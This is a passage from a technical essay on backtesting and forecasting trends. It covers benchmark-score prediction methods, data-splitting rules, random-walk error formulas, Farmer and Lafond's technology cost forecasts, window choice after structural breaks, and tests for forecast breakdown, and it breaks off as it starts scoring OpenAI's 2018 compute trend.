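| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Search++ | 2.3 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| mRMR++ | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| AnchorPoints | 4.9 | 11.7 | 10.1 |

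In the ordinary test, mRMR++ was the most accurate method, with little more than half the error of the simple average, but on the strongest models its error was two to three times that of the simple average. Bowyer and colleagues tested eight methods, including variants of mRMR++ and Search++ that are not in the table. Six beat the simple average in the ordinary test, but only AIPW did so on the strongest models, and its lead there is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. AIPW starts from the simple average and adjusts it if other models' results suggest that the sampled questions are easier or harder than the rest.

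The other elaborate methods did worse because they relied on questions that separate weak models from one another. A much stronger model may answer nearly all of those correctly, in which case its answers are little help in estimating its full score. The simple average avoids this problem because it doesn't use other models' results. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) had already found the same pattern across 11 methods and 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*.

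An earlier test, in *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), was more reassuring. Maia Polo and colleagues split models by date and held out the newest 75%, which spanned three months for two datasets and six months for a third. Their main method was about as accurate as when they held out only the last few weeks or months. This doesn't contradict the later results, because new models on a public leaderboard are often small or cheap, so a split by date can leave many test models within the range of ability of the older ones. The method was also a form of gp-IRT, which lost less accuracy in Bowyer and colleagues' test than any other elaborate method except AIPW.

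These studies predict a model's score on a benchmark from part of that benchmark, which is easier than forecasting the score of a model that doesn't exist yet. They still support the narrower point that the ranking of methods on a random split can reverse when the test models are stronger than the training models, and that the simplest method may then do best. This point also applies to trend models.

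### Rules for splitting AI data

A backtest of an AI trend should split the data by release date, not by number of models, because companies release models at irregular intervals. If the forecast is about the frontier, the test should score it only on later models that meet the definition of "frontier" used in the fit. Otherwise, dozens of small models can outweigh the few frontier models in the score.

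Variants of one model should stay on the same side of the split, because their results are far from independent. A developer may release a model in several sizes, or with several settings for how long it reasons, and researchers may run it at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random its answers are). If every value in the invented series appears twice, as if each model had an identical variant, the leave-one-out RMSE falls from 0.42 to 0.37. The data contain no new information, but each held-out value has a copy in the fit. Bowyer and colleagues avoided this by keeping runs of the same model at different temperatures on the same side of the split.

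It is less clear whether to hold out a whole model family, such as all of Meta's Llama models. Bowyer and colleagues tried this with five families and six benchmarks. The RMSE of mRMR++ rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 percentage points, and most other methods also changed little. In their data, moving to stronger models affected error far more than moving to an unfamiliar family. The result may differ for trends with only 20 or 30 points, where one family can supply a fifth of the data. A split by date separates most variants correctly, but it doesn't correctly separate a new version of an old model if that version is released after the forecast origin. The forecaster can drop such a version or keep it in a separate test.

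The fit should also use the data vintage from the forecast origin, meaning the dataset as it stood at that time. Removing later models from today's dataset doesn't recreate that vintage, because researchers may since have corrected the values for earlier models, added models they had missed or changed the rules for inclusion. In the invented series, suppose the first published estimate for year 8 was 3.7, a factor of two too low, and researchers later corrected it to 4. A backtest on today's data gives an RMSE of 1.08 on the final holdout. A forecast made in year 8 would have used the lower value and had an RMSE of 1.23.

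The best remedy is an archived copy of the dataset. Without one, the forecaster can partly rebuild the old vintage. For a capability index, that means removing every model, benchmark and test result published after the origin and estimating the whole index again. Cutting off today's index at the origin still lets in later information, because later results have changed the older models' scores. For compute estimates, rebuilding means going back to the figures and assumptions published at the time. The forecaster must also choose a vintage for the outcomes. The latest figures are usually the most accurate, but if the measure's definition has since changed, the forecast should be scored on the old definition.

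Finally, the forecaster should fix the horizon, origins, window and error measure before looking at any results, because someone free to choose them afterwards can make the same line look good or bad. The sequential tests of the invented series gave RMSEs from 0.34 to 0.84, depending only on the horizon and the window. Even for the single final holdout, one could report a mean absolute error of 1.0, an RMSE of 1.08 or an error of 1.5 in the last year. The horizon should match the forecast that the test is meant to support. If the forecast is for three years ahead, a low error at one year is weak evidence for it, even if there are many more one-year results.

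## How forecast errors grow with the horizon, with and without a break

Forecasters could infer more about a five-year forecast from a low one-year error if they knew how errors grow between the two horizons. That growth depends on whether shocks to the trend fade or last.

In the straight-line model with independent errors, y = a + bt + u, they fade at once. A value that lands above the line this year tells the forecaster nothing about next year's value. A random walk with drift works differently:

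yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each value starts from the previous one and adds the drift μ, which is the average yearly change and plays the part of the slope b, plus a new shock n. Adding up the steps from year 0 gives

yₜ = y₀ + μt + n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ

so every past shock is still in the current value. If an AI company finishes a large model six months late and the next one on schedule, the delay is a shock of the fading kind. An unusually large model that sets the size of all its successors is a permanent one.

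Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, worked out what this does to forecasts. For a forecaster who knows the parameters exactly, the variance of the error is σ² at every horizon for the straight line, and τσ² for the random walk, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and τ is the horizon in years. A real forecaster has to estimate the parameters from T past values, which adds further terms:

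- straight line: σ² × (1 + 4/T + 12τ/T² + 12τ²/T³), approximately
- random walk with drift: σ² × (τ + τ²/T)

With 20 yearly values and noise of 0.2 orders of magnitude, the typical errors in orders of magnitude are as follows.

| Horizon | Straight line, independent errors | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 10 years | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 20 years | 0.31 | 1.26 |

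The two models' expected forecast errors are about the same at one year, but by 20 years one is a factor of 2 and the other a factor of 18.

Choosing the wrong model can therefore make a forecast look far more certain than it is. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 values from a random walk that grew 2.5% per period with shocks of 5%, and fitted straight lines to them. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.04 percentage points for the slope, but the fitted slopes varied by 0.51, about 12 times as much. When they instead fitted a random-walk model to data from a straight line, the formula overstated the uncertainty about tenfold, which wastes information but doesn't produce false confidence.

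The data rarely show which model is right. Clements and Hendry tested four models on British national income from 1870 to 1993, moving the forecast origin forward one year at a time. The plain straight line was the least accurate for forecasts up to 50 years ahead. Beyond that it beat the random walk, but this comparison uses few forecasts. AI data series are much shorter.

### Farmer and Lafond's formula

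Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the random walk to forecast the costs of technologies and to calculate how large the errors should be. Their derivation takes five steps:

1. Estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes in the logarithm of cost. The values in the middle cancel out, which leaves μ̂ = (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ) / m.
2. Forecast the value τ years ahead as yₜ + μ̂τ.
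3. Subtract the forecast from the actual value. The error is τ(μ − μ̂) plus the sum of the next τ shocks.
4. Suppose the shocks are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation K, the volatility. The average of m shocks has variance K²/m, so the error in the drift contributes τ²K²/m. The future shocks contribute τK². The two parts are independent, so their variances add up to K²(τ + τ²/m).
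5. Divide the error by K̂, the estimate of K from the same m changes, so that errors from calm and volatile technologies become comparable.

The expected squared error, in units of K̂², is then

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate over the horizon and which no amount of past data can reduce. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift. It grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong yearly rate adds the same mistake every year, and it shrinks as m rises. The factor in front appears because K has to be estimated. When K̂ is too small, the error is large in units of K̂, and these underestimates raise the average by more than overestimates lower it. The formula needs m to be greater than 3, and for large m the factor is close to 1.

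For a five-year forecast based on m = 5 changes, the bracketed term is 5 + 5 = 10 and the factor is 4/2 = 2. The expected squared error is therefore 20, and the typical error is about 4.5 estimated standard deviations. With m = 16, the bracketed term is 5 + 1.56, the factor is 15/13, and the typical error falls to about 2.8. If the estimated standard deviation K̂ is 0.2 orders of magnitude, the forecast will typically be off by a factor of about 8 with the short window and 3.5 with the long one.

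When the horizon τ equals m, drift error and future shocks contribute equally to the forecast error. Errors grow roughly with the square root of τ at much shorter horizons, and roughly in proportion to τ at much longer ones. When a forecast extends further into the future than the data reach into the past, most of the expected error comes from misestimating the growth rate.

The formula does not include the technology's drift or volatility, so Farmer and Lafond could pool errors from transistors and milk in one test. They had to pool errors because many of their series had only 15 or 20 values.

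### The test on 53 technologies

In "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?", Farmer and Lafond started with yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, mostly from a database built at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They tested forecasts by sequential holdout, with a rolling window of m = 5 yearly changes. From every possible origin, they forecast every later year with data, up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

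These forecasts overlap, so Farmer and Lafond simulated copies of the whole dataset under their model, ran the same backtest on each copy, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were too large. The mean squared error was about twice the prediction, so the typical error was about 1.4 times as large. Farmer and Lafond explained the gap by letting shocks carry over from one year to the next:

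yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here v is a fresh shock and θ is the share of it that returns a year later. When successive shocks tend to go in the same direction, they cancel out less often, so long forecasts are less accurate. With θ = 0.63, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between successive yearly changes, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon. The predicted distribution of errors also fit the real one.

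They chose 0.63 to match the errors, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When they estimated θ directly from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, and the test on the distribution of errors rejected that value. These direct estimates are poor because the series are so short. Something besides carried-over shocks may also have enlarged the errors, and occasional changes in the drift are an obvious candidate.

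Their test of longer windows is better evidence that growth rates were fairly stable. Errors fell as the window length m rose from 4 to 16, about as fast as they would with constant parameters. If drifts had changed often, longer windows would have produced larger errors because they included outdated data. The pattern continued for windows longer than 16, though fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test them.

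Progress tended to be slower than forecast at long horizons. This bias was not significant up to 11 years ahead. There was some evidence of it beyond 11 years, but that evidence came from fewer technologies and far fewer forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar modules. Their data had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 a year in natural logarithms and a volatility of 0.15. They gave a probability of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. With θ set to zero, the same calculation gives about 1%. Their median forecast for 2023 works out at $0.30 per watt in 2013 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the actual module cost in 2023 at about $0.26 in 2020 dollars. Adjusting for inflation widens the gap somewhat, but it is still well within one standard deviation of the forecast. One success,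 for a technology already famous for falling prices, is little evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

### Forecasting from experience instead of time

A trend line uses the date to predict progress, although the date doesn't cause it. An experience curve instead uses cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, on the theory that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time that total doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two approaches on 51 of the 53 technologies, again with m = 5. They related each yearly change in log cost to the change in log cumulative production. They assumed that future production was known, which gave the experience curve an advantage that no real forecaster has.

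Even so, it did only slightly better than the time trend. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. The two perform similarly because cumulative production tends to grow at a nearly constant rate, since adding up all past output smooths out good and bad years. If it grows by exactly r a year and costs change by ω for each unit of growth, costs drift by a constant ωr a year, and the two models are the same. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated a yearly change in log price of −0.1209 from production and −0.1213 from time alone.

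Forecasts based on time and forecasts based on production diverge if production stops growing at its old rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer note that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing as they have, so their growth must slow before then. Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour if costs depend on time, and $12 to $15 if they depend on production, under plausible production scenarios.

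Forecasters of AI capability face a similar choice between plotting scores against release dates and plotting them against training compute. While compute grows steadily, a backtest will hardly distinguish the two. If compute growth changes, the compute-based curve may be more accurate, but only if the forecaster can also predict compute well.

### What a break adds

So far the drift has stayed constant. Suppose instead that it changes by δ just after the forecast origin. Each later year now adds δ to the error, so after τ years the forecast is wrong by an extra δτ. The expected squared error becomes

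K² × (τ + τ²/m) + δ²τ²

If the shift came s years before the origin, and s is no more than m, then s of the m changes in the window already reflect the new drift. The estimated drift has moved by a share s/m of the shift and still has to move by the rest, so the extra term is

δ² × (1 − s/m)² × τ²

The term is zero once the whole window lies after the break.

A break term grows with τ², while the accumulation of shocks grows only with τ. For a shift just after the origin, it exceeds all the ordinary error once

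τ > 1 / [(δ/K)² − 1/m]

This never happens if δ is at most K/√m, the standard error of the estimated drift, because the forecaster was already allowing for a mistake of that size.

The table applies this to a trend that grows 0.6 orders of magnitude a year (about 4x), with independent shocks and a volatility of 0.2.

| Fall in drift | New growth per year | Break overtakes ordinary error, m = 5 | Break overtakes ordinary error, m = 16 |
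|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5x | Never | Never |
| 0.1 | 3.2x | After 20 years | After 5.3 years |
| 0.2 | 2.5x | After 1.3 years | After 1.1 years |
| 0.3 | 2x | Within the first year | Within the first year |

When growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, the break causes most of the forecast error almost from the start, long before a statistical test is likely to detect it. With m = 16, the typical error at five years is 0.51 orders of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) without the break and 1.59 orders of magnitude (a factor of 39) with it. If the shocks carry over with θ = 0.63, ordinary errors are larger, and the error from the break takes about a year to exceed them.

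The next table gives the typical error, in orders of magnitude, of a five-year forecast made some years after the same fall of 0.3.

| Years since the shift | Window m = 5 | Window m = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The long window is better only right at the break and again many years later, so forecasters need a rule for when to drop old data. A break inside the window also raises the estimated volatility, K̂, because the old and new yearly changes differ, but the increase is too small to warn the forecaster. Eight years after the break, the 16-year window would give a K̂ of about 0.25 instead of 0.2. The formula for known volatility would then predict a typical error of 0.65, while the actual typical error would be 0.91.

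### Are breaks too rare to matter?

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that several of their series contain clear breaks. They did not model these breaks, but argue that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent forecasting. Because the pooled errors include the breaks, the error ranges allow for them at the rate they appeared in the data. An error range calculated from one smooth series makes no such allowance.

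The strength of this argument depends on which breaks could have appeared in the data. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, judging each by its full series, including the years the backtest was meant to forecast. A technology that improved for a decade and then stalled or reversed is more likely to fail such a test. One of the 13 is nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by an average of 0.13 a year in natural logarithms. A forecaster working from an early origin would not have known which technologies to leave out. The exclusion makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but it removes some of the worst outcomes from the data.

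The remaining sample is also biased. Farmer and Lafond chose series mainly because data were available, and Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias because so much of the data comes from published examples of experience curves. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals. Many of those series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil shock raised the cost of the chemical industry's main raw material. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) lists biased data selection and overfitting among the practices that make technology forecasts unreliable.

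The short window also makes this a lenient test. With m = 5, a shift in drift smaller than 0.45 times the volatility cannot become the main source of error at any horizon. A shift in drift and an error in estimating the drift both add a term in τ², so moderate breaks are hard to tell apart from ordinary estimation error. The results for longer windows partly address this objection, but only for technologies with long records.

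The evidence suggests that large breaks were uncommon among technologies that, in hindsight, kept improving. This is a reason to doubt that every trend will fail soon, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular trend will break, which someone relying on a single AI forecast needs.

### How well AI trends fit this reference class

Algorithmic efficiency is the most direct match, since the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is a kind of unit cost. Training compute is a weaker match because it is an amount that companies use and depends on how much they are willing to spend, which makes it more like production than cost. Farmer and Lafond left testing forecasts of production for future work. Production can also meet limits that costs do not, as when energy demand limits the growth of solar and wind power.

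Benchmark scores don't fit the model at all near their upper limit of 100%. Capability indices and time horizons have no upper limit, but they are not costs.

AI trends are also much faster. Training compute has grown about 4x a year, while DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the sample, improved by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and most of the others improved by 10% a year or less. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies were more volatile, and they fitted that relationship in two ways. Extending the fits to growth of 4x a year gives a volatility of 0.28 orders of magnitude with one and 0.47 with the other. With 15 past changes and independent shocks, a five-year forecast would then typically miss by a factor of 5 or 16, respectively. Both fits describe the same technologies, so most of this difference comes from extending them beyond the data.

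Data errors matter more in this method than in a fitted line, because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values in the window. An error in the last value affects both the starting point and the drift, so it reaches the forecast multiplied by 1 + τ/m. For example, a compute estimate that Epoch AI labels "confident" has a standard error of about 0.29 orders of magnitude. In a five-year forecast with m = 10, that error alone grows to 0.44 orders of magnitude, or a factor of nearly 3. A straight line fitted to many models depends less on any single estimate, although its usual error range is too narrow if shocks accumulate.

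Pooling errors across trends is also harder for AI. Farmer and Lafond could check their error ranges because they had dozens of technologies with largely separate histories. AI has a handful of main trends, and the same companies, chips and investment drive most of them. If spending on AI fell sharply, several trends could break together, and pooling their errors would mean counting one event as several separate misses.

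The trend in a total can also bend without a break in any of its parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into turbines, which became about 4% cheaper a year, and the remaining installation costs, which did not fall. As turbines become cheaper, the costs that don't fall make up more of the total. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, even if both components continue their old trends. Training compute similarly depends on spending, chip prices and the length of training runs. A forecaster with data on these parts can look for one that cannot keep growing. A backtest of the total would not reveal that limit until the trend had already started to bend.

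## Choosing how much past data to use and detecting a failed forecast

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that discarding the data from before a break in the growth trend, as forecasters usually do, can make the forecast worse. If growth changed two years ago, the older data pull the estimated growth rate toward its old value, so the forecast is biased, meaning that it misses in one direction on average. But they also make the estimate less noisy, and after a small or recent break this benefit can outweigh the bias.

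### When old data still help

The random walk with drift gives an exact rule. Suppose the forecaster has data on m yearly changes and the drift shifted by δ just before the last s changes. K is again the standard deviation of the yearly shocks.

With all m changes, the estimated drift has an expected squared error of K²/m from noise plus δ²(m − s)²/m² from the outdated changes. Using only the s new changes removes the second part but raises the first to K²/s. The old data therefore help if

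δ²(m − s)²/m² + K²/m < K²/s

Subtracting K²/m from both sides and multiplying by sm/(m − s) leaves

δ² × s(m − s)/m < K²

The same rule applies at every forecast horizon, because an error in the estimated drift grows with the horizon in the same way whichever data caused it.

In an example with m = 8 and K = δ = 0.3 orders of magnitude, the shift is as large as a typical yearly shock. One year after the break, the left side is 0.09 × 7/8 = 0.079, which is less than K² = 0.09, so the forecaster should keep the old data. After two years, the left side is 0.09 × 12/8 = 0.135, which is more than K², so the forecaster should drop the old data.

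Keeping only some of the old data can be even better. The table shows the typical error in the estimated drift, in orders of magnitude per year.

| Years since the break | New changes only | New changes and one old one | All eight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.260 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0.212 | 0.200 | 0.249 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.147 | 0.184 |

Pesaran and Timmermann found the same pattern in regressions with other explanatory variables. The best share of old data to include is larger if the break is small, if few observations have arrived since, or if the data became noisier at the break. Training compute data may meet the last condition, because estimates for recent closed models often rely on less published information.

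The standard error of the difference between the old and new average growth rates is K × √[m / (s(m − s))], so under the rule, dropping all the old data helps once the true shift exceeds one standard error. A test at the 5% level requires an estimated shift of 1.96 standard errors. Even if the forecaster knows K and the break date, that test detects a shift of exactly one standard error only 17% of the time. A forecaster who keeps all the old data until a break is statistically significant will therefore often keep them too long.

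### When the date and size are unknown

In practice the forecaster has to estimate δ and s from the same short series. If they use the estimated shift in the rule, they will drop the old data in about a third of series with no break, even if they test only one date, chosen in advance. Searching the series for the break date makes false alarms more frequent.

Pesaran and Timmermann simulated this problem with samples of 100 to 200 observations. In one case, a small break came after observation 25 of 100, leaving 75 observations after it. The estimated break date averaged 16, and two of the methods used 87 observations on average. With larger breaks, the windows were close to the right length. The method that used estimates of the break to calculate the best share of old data generally did slightly worse than dropping everything before the estimated date, because errors in the estimates cancelled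 out the theoretical gain.

They also tried choosing the window by how accurately it forecasts recent data. The forecaster reserves the latest part of the sample, forecasts it from windows with different starting dates, and keeps the starting date with the smallest error. This worked well after many breaks, and when there was no break, its squared error was only 2% or 3% higher than that of the full sample. But the simulations reserved a quarter of the sample for the comparison. For an AI trend with 20 points, the choice among a dozen or so windows would rest on five forecasts from each.

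### Alternatives to a hard cut

The forecaster can make a forecast from each window length and average them instead of choosing one window. Recent data are in every window and the oldest data only in the longest, so recent data count for more, and the forecaster doesn't have to date a break. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, calculated the gain for a random walk whose drift shifts once in 100 observations. After a shift as large as a typical shock, averaging reduced the squared error of a one-step forecast by about 0.2 to 0.4 times the shock variance, compared with using the full sample. With no shift, averaging increased the squared error by about 0.01 times the shock variance.

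They also compared averaging with a hard cut at an estimated break date. Averaging was better for shifts of up to three quarters the size of a typical shock, and the hard cut was better when the shift was as large as the shock. On weekly returns for 20 stock-index futures, the errors from averaging were about 3% smaller than those from the hard cut, but only about 0.1% smaller than those from a plain expanding window.

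A second alternative is to down-weight old data exponentially, giving each change a fixed fraction γ of the weight of the next one. With γ = 0.95, the estimated drift is never more precise than an average of 39 changes, however long the series is. Pesaran and Pick note that the best γ depends on the size and date of the break, which the forecaster doesn't know. In their calculations, γ = 0.95 did better than window averaging after large shifts and worse after small ones, while γ = 0.99 did the reverse.

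Hendry, Clements and Castle recommend robust forecasts, which start from the latest observation. If the level of a trend has jumped, the forecaster keeps the fitted slope but extends it from the last value instead of from the fitted line. If the growth rate has shifted, the forecaster also replaces the fitted slope with the latest change. The forecast made just before the break still fails, but the error doesn't carry over into later forecasts.

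Restarting from the latest value also carries that value's noise into the forecast. Around a stable straight line with independent errors, restarting the level doubles the variance of the forecast error, which makes the typical error about 41% larger. Using the latest change as the drift adds much more error at long horizons. On the same line, a five-year forecast would typically miss by almost eight times the noise in a single value. These methods suit forecasts one step ahead, where restarting helps most and adds the least noise.

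The next table compares the options for a random walk with eight past changes and K = 0.3. It shows the typical error of a five-year forecast, in orders of magnitude, assuming that any break came two years before the forecast origin.

| Method | No break | Growth fell from 4x to 2x a year | Growth fell from 4x a year to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight changes | 0.86 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Last two changes only | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
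| Average over windows of two to eight changes | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.79 |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.92 |
| Latest change only | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

When the trend doesn't break, using only the latest change raises the typical error from a factor of 7 to a factor of 44, while window averaging raises it only to a factor of 8. After growth halves, averaging even does slightly better than using the last two changes, which are all the data from the new regime. Averaging gives much less protection if progress stops altogether.

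### Testing whether a forecast has failed

These methods limit the damage from a break that the forecaster can't identify. The forecaster may also want to know whether the forecasts have already become worse than their past record suggested. Testing for a break in the trend isn't enough to determine this, because breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change, according to Rossi (2021) in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*.

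Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, proposed testing the forecast errors directly. With squared error as the loss, the test works as follows:

1. Fit the trend model to the first m observations and calculate the average squared in-sample error.
2. Forecast the next n observations and square each error.
3. Subtract the in-sample average from each squared forecast error. The result is the surprise loss.
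4. Calculate t = √n × (average surprise loss) / σ̂, where σ̂ estimates the noise in that average.
5. Conclude that the forecast has broken down, at the 5% level, if t is above 1.645.

In the simplest case, the forecaster fits the model once and the squared errors are uncorrelated. Then σ̂ is √(1 + n/m) times the standard deviation of the squared forecast errors. The √(1 + n/m) factor accounts for uncertainty about the in-sample average.

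Suppose a model has an average squared error of 0.04 on five past changes, and its squared errors on the next five are 0.01, 0.09, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.25. The average surprise loss is 0.11 − 0.04 = 0.07, σ̂ is 0.122, and t is 1.28. The typical error has risen from 0.20 to 0.33, but the increase is not statistically significant.

In-sample error understates out-of-sample error even without a break, so Giacomini and Rossi subtract a correction of 2kσ²/m from the average surprise loss, where k is the number of parameters and σ² is the noise variance. They derived the correction for explanatory variables whose mean and variance stay constant, but in a trend line the explanatory variable is time, which keeps increasing. If a straight line is fitted to ten yearly values with independent noise and scored on the next ten, its expected squared error is three times as large out of sample as in sample,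 even when the trend doesn't change. This happens because the effect of an error in the slope grows each year. The correction removes only a quarter of the gap between the two errors. A forecaster can avoid most of this problem by applying the test to one-year changes, where the model is a constant.

A significant result doesn't show why the forecast failed, and the cause may only be noisier data. Giacomini and Rossi suggest regressing surprise losses on other variables to explain breakdowns and predict new ones. For a model of US inflation, they linked breakdowns to the volatility of inflation and changes in Federal Reserve policy. Someone forecasting AI progress could try spending or chip supply as explanatory variables, but ten surprise losses are too few for such a regression.

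### Why a larger break can be harder to detect

*Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* (Perron and Yamamoto, 2018) showed that the test depends heavily on where the forecaster divides the data. If the forecaster fits the model once, the test is equivalent to testing for a change in average loss at exactly that division. It works best if the break happened there, but the forecaster usually doesn't know where the break happened.

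Suppose growth falls from 0.6 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year halfway through the in-sample period. The estimated drift is then 0.45. Apart from noise, this is 0.15 too low for changes in the first half of the period and 0.15 too high for all changes after that, including those out of sample. Because the errors are the same size in and out of sample, the average surprise loss is about zero, and the test does not detect the shift. It would not detect a shift ten times as large either.

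Refitting the model as new data arrive makes detection harder. A model refitted on an expanding or rolling window gradually adapts to the new growth rate, so forecast errors rise sharply after the break and then shrink. In models that use the previous value as an input, a larger break can make the rise shorter, until it looks like a single outlier. The break can also inflate σ̂, which lowers t. In Perron and Yamamoto's simulations, the chance of detection sometimes fell toward zero as the break grew. They therefore recommend fitting the model only once for this test, even though refitting usually forecasts better.

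Their first alternative, the double sup-Wald test, tries many lengths of the in-sample period. For each length, it searches the out-of-sample losses for the date at which their average changed most. The test statistic is the largest value over all lengths and dates. The second, a UDmax test on total losses, joins the in-sample and out-of-sample losses and looks for up to five changes. When the model was fitted only once, these two were the only tests whose chance of detecting a break rose with its size in every design they tried.

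The searches require higher critical values and more data. Perron and Yamamoto measured the power of their tests on series of 150 observations. Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024), in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, used 500 observations to study series in which the effects of shocks fade very slowly. The standard double sup-Wald test raised too many false alarms in such series, so they developed a version that allows for slow fading. They applied it to European electricity prices and found a breakdown, which they attribute to the energy crisis that began in 2021. The effects of shocks to AI trends may also fade slowly, but the data on those trends contain fewer than 500 observations.

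### Very short failures

Tests based on averages can also miss a brief failure because, as Casini points out, a few bad years barely change the average over a long out-of-sample period. His test divides that period into short blocks and looks for a sudden change from one block to the next. It improves most on earlier tests when the failure is brief and comes near the end of the data.

A miss can even be so large that a test fails to detect it. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, studied tests that compare two forecasting methods by their average loss. One huge error raises the average loss and the estimated noise equally fast, so the test statistic stays near 1. The same happens in the Giacomini–Rossi test. With ten observations on each side of the division, nine perfect forecasts and one enormous miss give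 a t-statistic of about 0.75, however large the miss is.

Iacone and colleagues instead use a test that Andrews designed to detect instability at the end of a sample. It compares the latest loss with the distribution of earlier losses, and a loss far outside that distribution signals a failure. They also advise excluding short periods of extreme instability, such as the COVID-19 recession, from the average when comparing forecasts. This advice is risky for AI trends because a large miss in the latest year may be the first sign of a new regime.

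The end-of-sample test needs few observations after the break but many before it. If nothing has changed, the latest of 20 losses has a 5% chance of being the largest, so a test at the 5% level needs at least 20 losses. With ten, the lowest possible false-alarm rate is 10%. Even with 20, if growth has just shifted by the size of one typical shock, the latest loss has only about a 15% chance of being the largest.

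### What ten or twenty points can show

The table gives approximate chances of detecting a shift in yearly growth when the forecaster splits the data exactly at the break. The forecaster applies either the Giacomini–Rossi test or a direct comparison of average growth before and after the break. The direct comparison assumes that the volatility is known. Both tests use the 5% significance level.

| Yearly changes before and after the break | Size of the shift | Giacomini–Rossi test | Direct comparison of growth |
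|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | K | 16% | 35% |
| 5 and 5 | 2K | 44% | 89% |
| 10 and 10 | K | 23% | 61% |
| 10 and 10 | 2K | 68% | 99% |

If K is 0.3, a shift of K is a fall in growth from 4x to 2x a year. With ten yearly changes, half of them after the break, the Giacomini–Rossi test would miss this fall about five times out of six. With 20, it would still miss it more than three times out of four. The test would probably detect a complete stop in growth, which is a shift of 2K, with 20 changes, but by then the stop would have lasted ten years.

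The direct comparison does better because a shift in growth changes the average error immediately, while a small shift barely affects the average squared error. But the Giacomini–Rossi test can also detect other problems, such as an increase in noise. All these figures are optimistic, because a real forecaster would have to search for the break date and estimate the volatility.

The normal approximation behind the 1.645 threshold is also doubtful for such short series. In Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, the false-alarm rate was about right with at least 100 observations both in-sample and out-of-sample. With 50 in-sample observations, the test raised too many false alarms, and the correction for overfitting did not fix this when the model was fitted only once.

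If shocks accumulate, using quarterly values instead of yearly ones doesn't make a shift in growth easier to detect. The estimated drift depends only on the first and last values, so its precision depends on how many years the data cover. More frequent data help when most of the noise is independent measurement error, which averages out.

A non-significant result from 10 or 20 points is therefore almost no evidence that a trend is stable. The forecaster can miss fewer breaks by accepting more false alarms. *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy* (Chiu, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) proposes setting the significance level according to how harmful it would be to miss a break, since standard levels put most of the weight on avoiding false alarms. Raising the level from 5% to 20% increases the direct comparison's chance of detecting a shift of K from 35% to 62% when there are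 five changes on each side.

For a short AI data series, it may be better to hedge against a break, for instance by averaging forecasts fitted to different lengths of past data, than to wait for a test to detect one.

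## Training compute and the growth trend since 2018

An early and influential trend line for training compute proved badly wrong within about two years. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. Its data ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AI Impacts, a research group that kept a copy of the original wording and chart, quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months in the text and 3.43 months for the fitted line. OpenAI later rounded this to 3.4 months, or 11.5x growth a year.

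OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but thought it could continue for several more years if the economic incentives were strong enough. This was not a firm forecast, so extending the trend line shows how a forecaster who relied on it would have done.

### Scoring the 2018 trend

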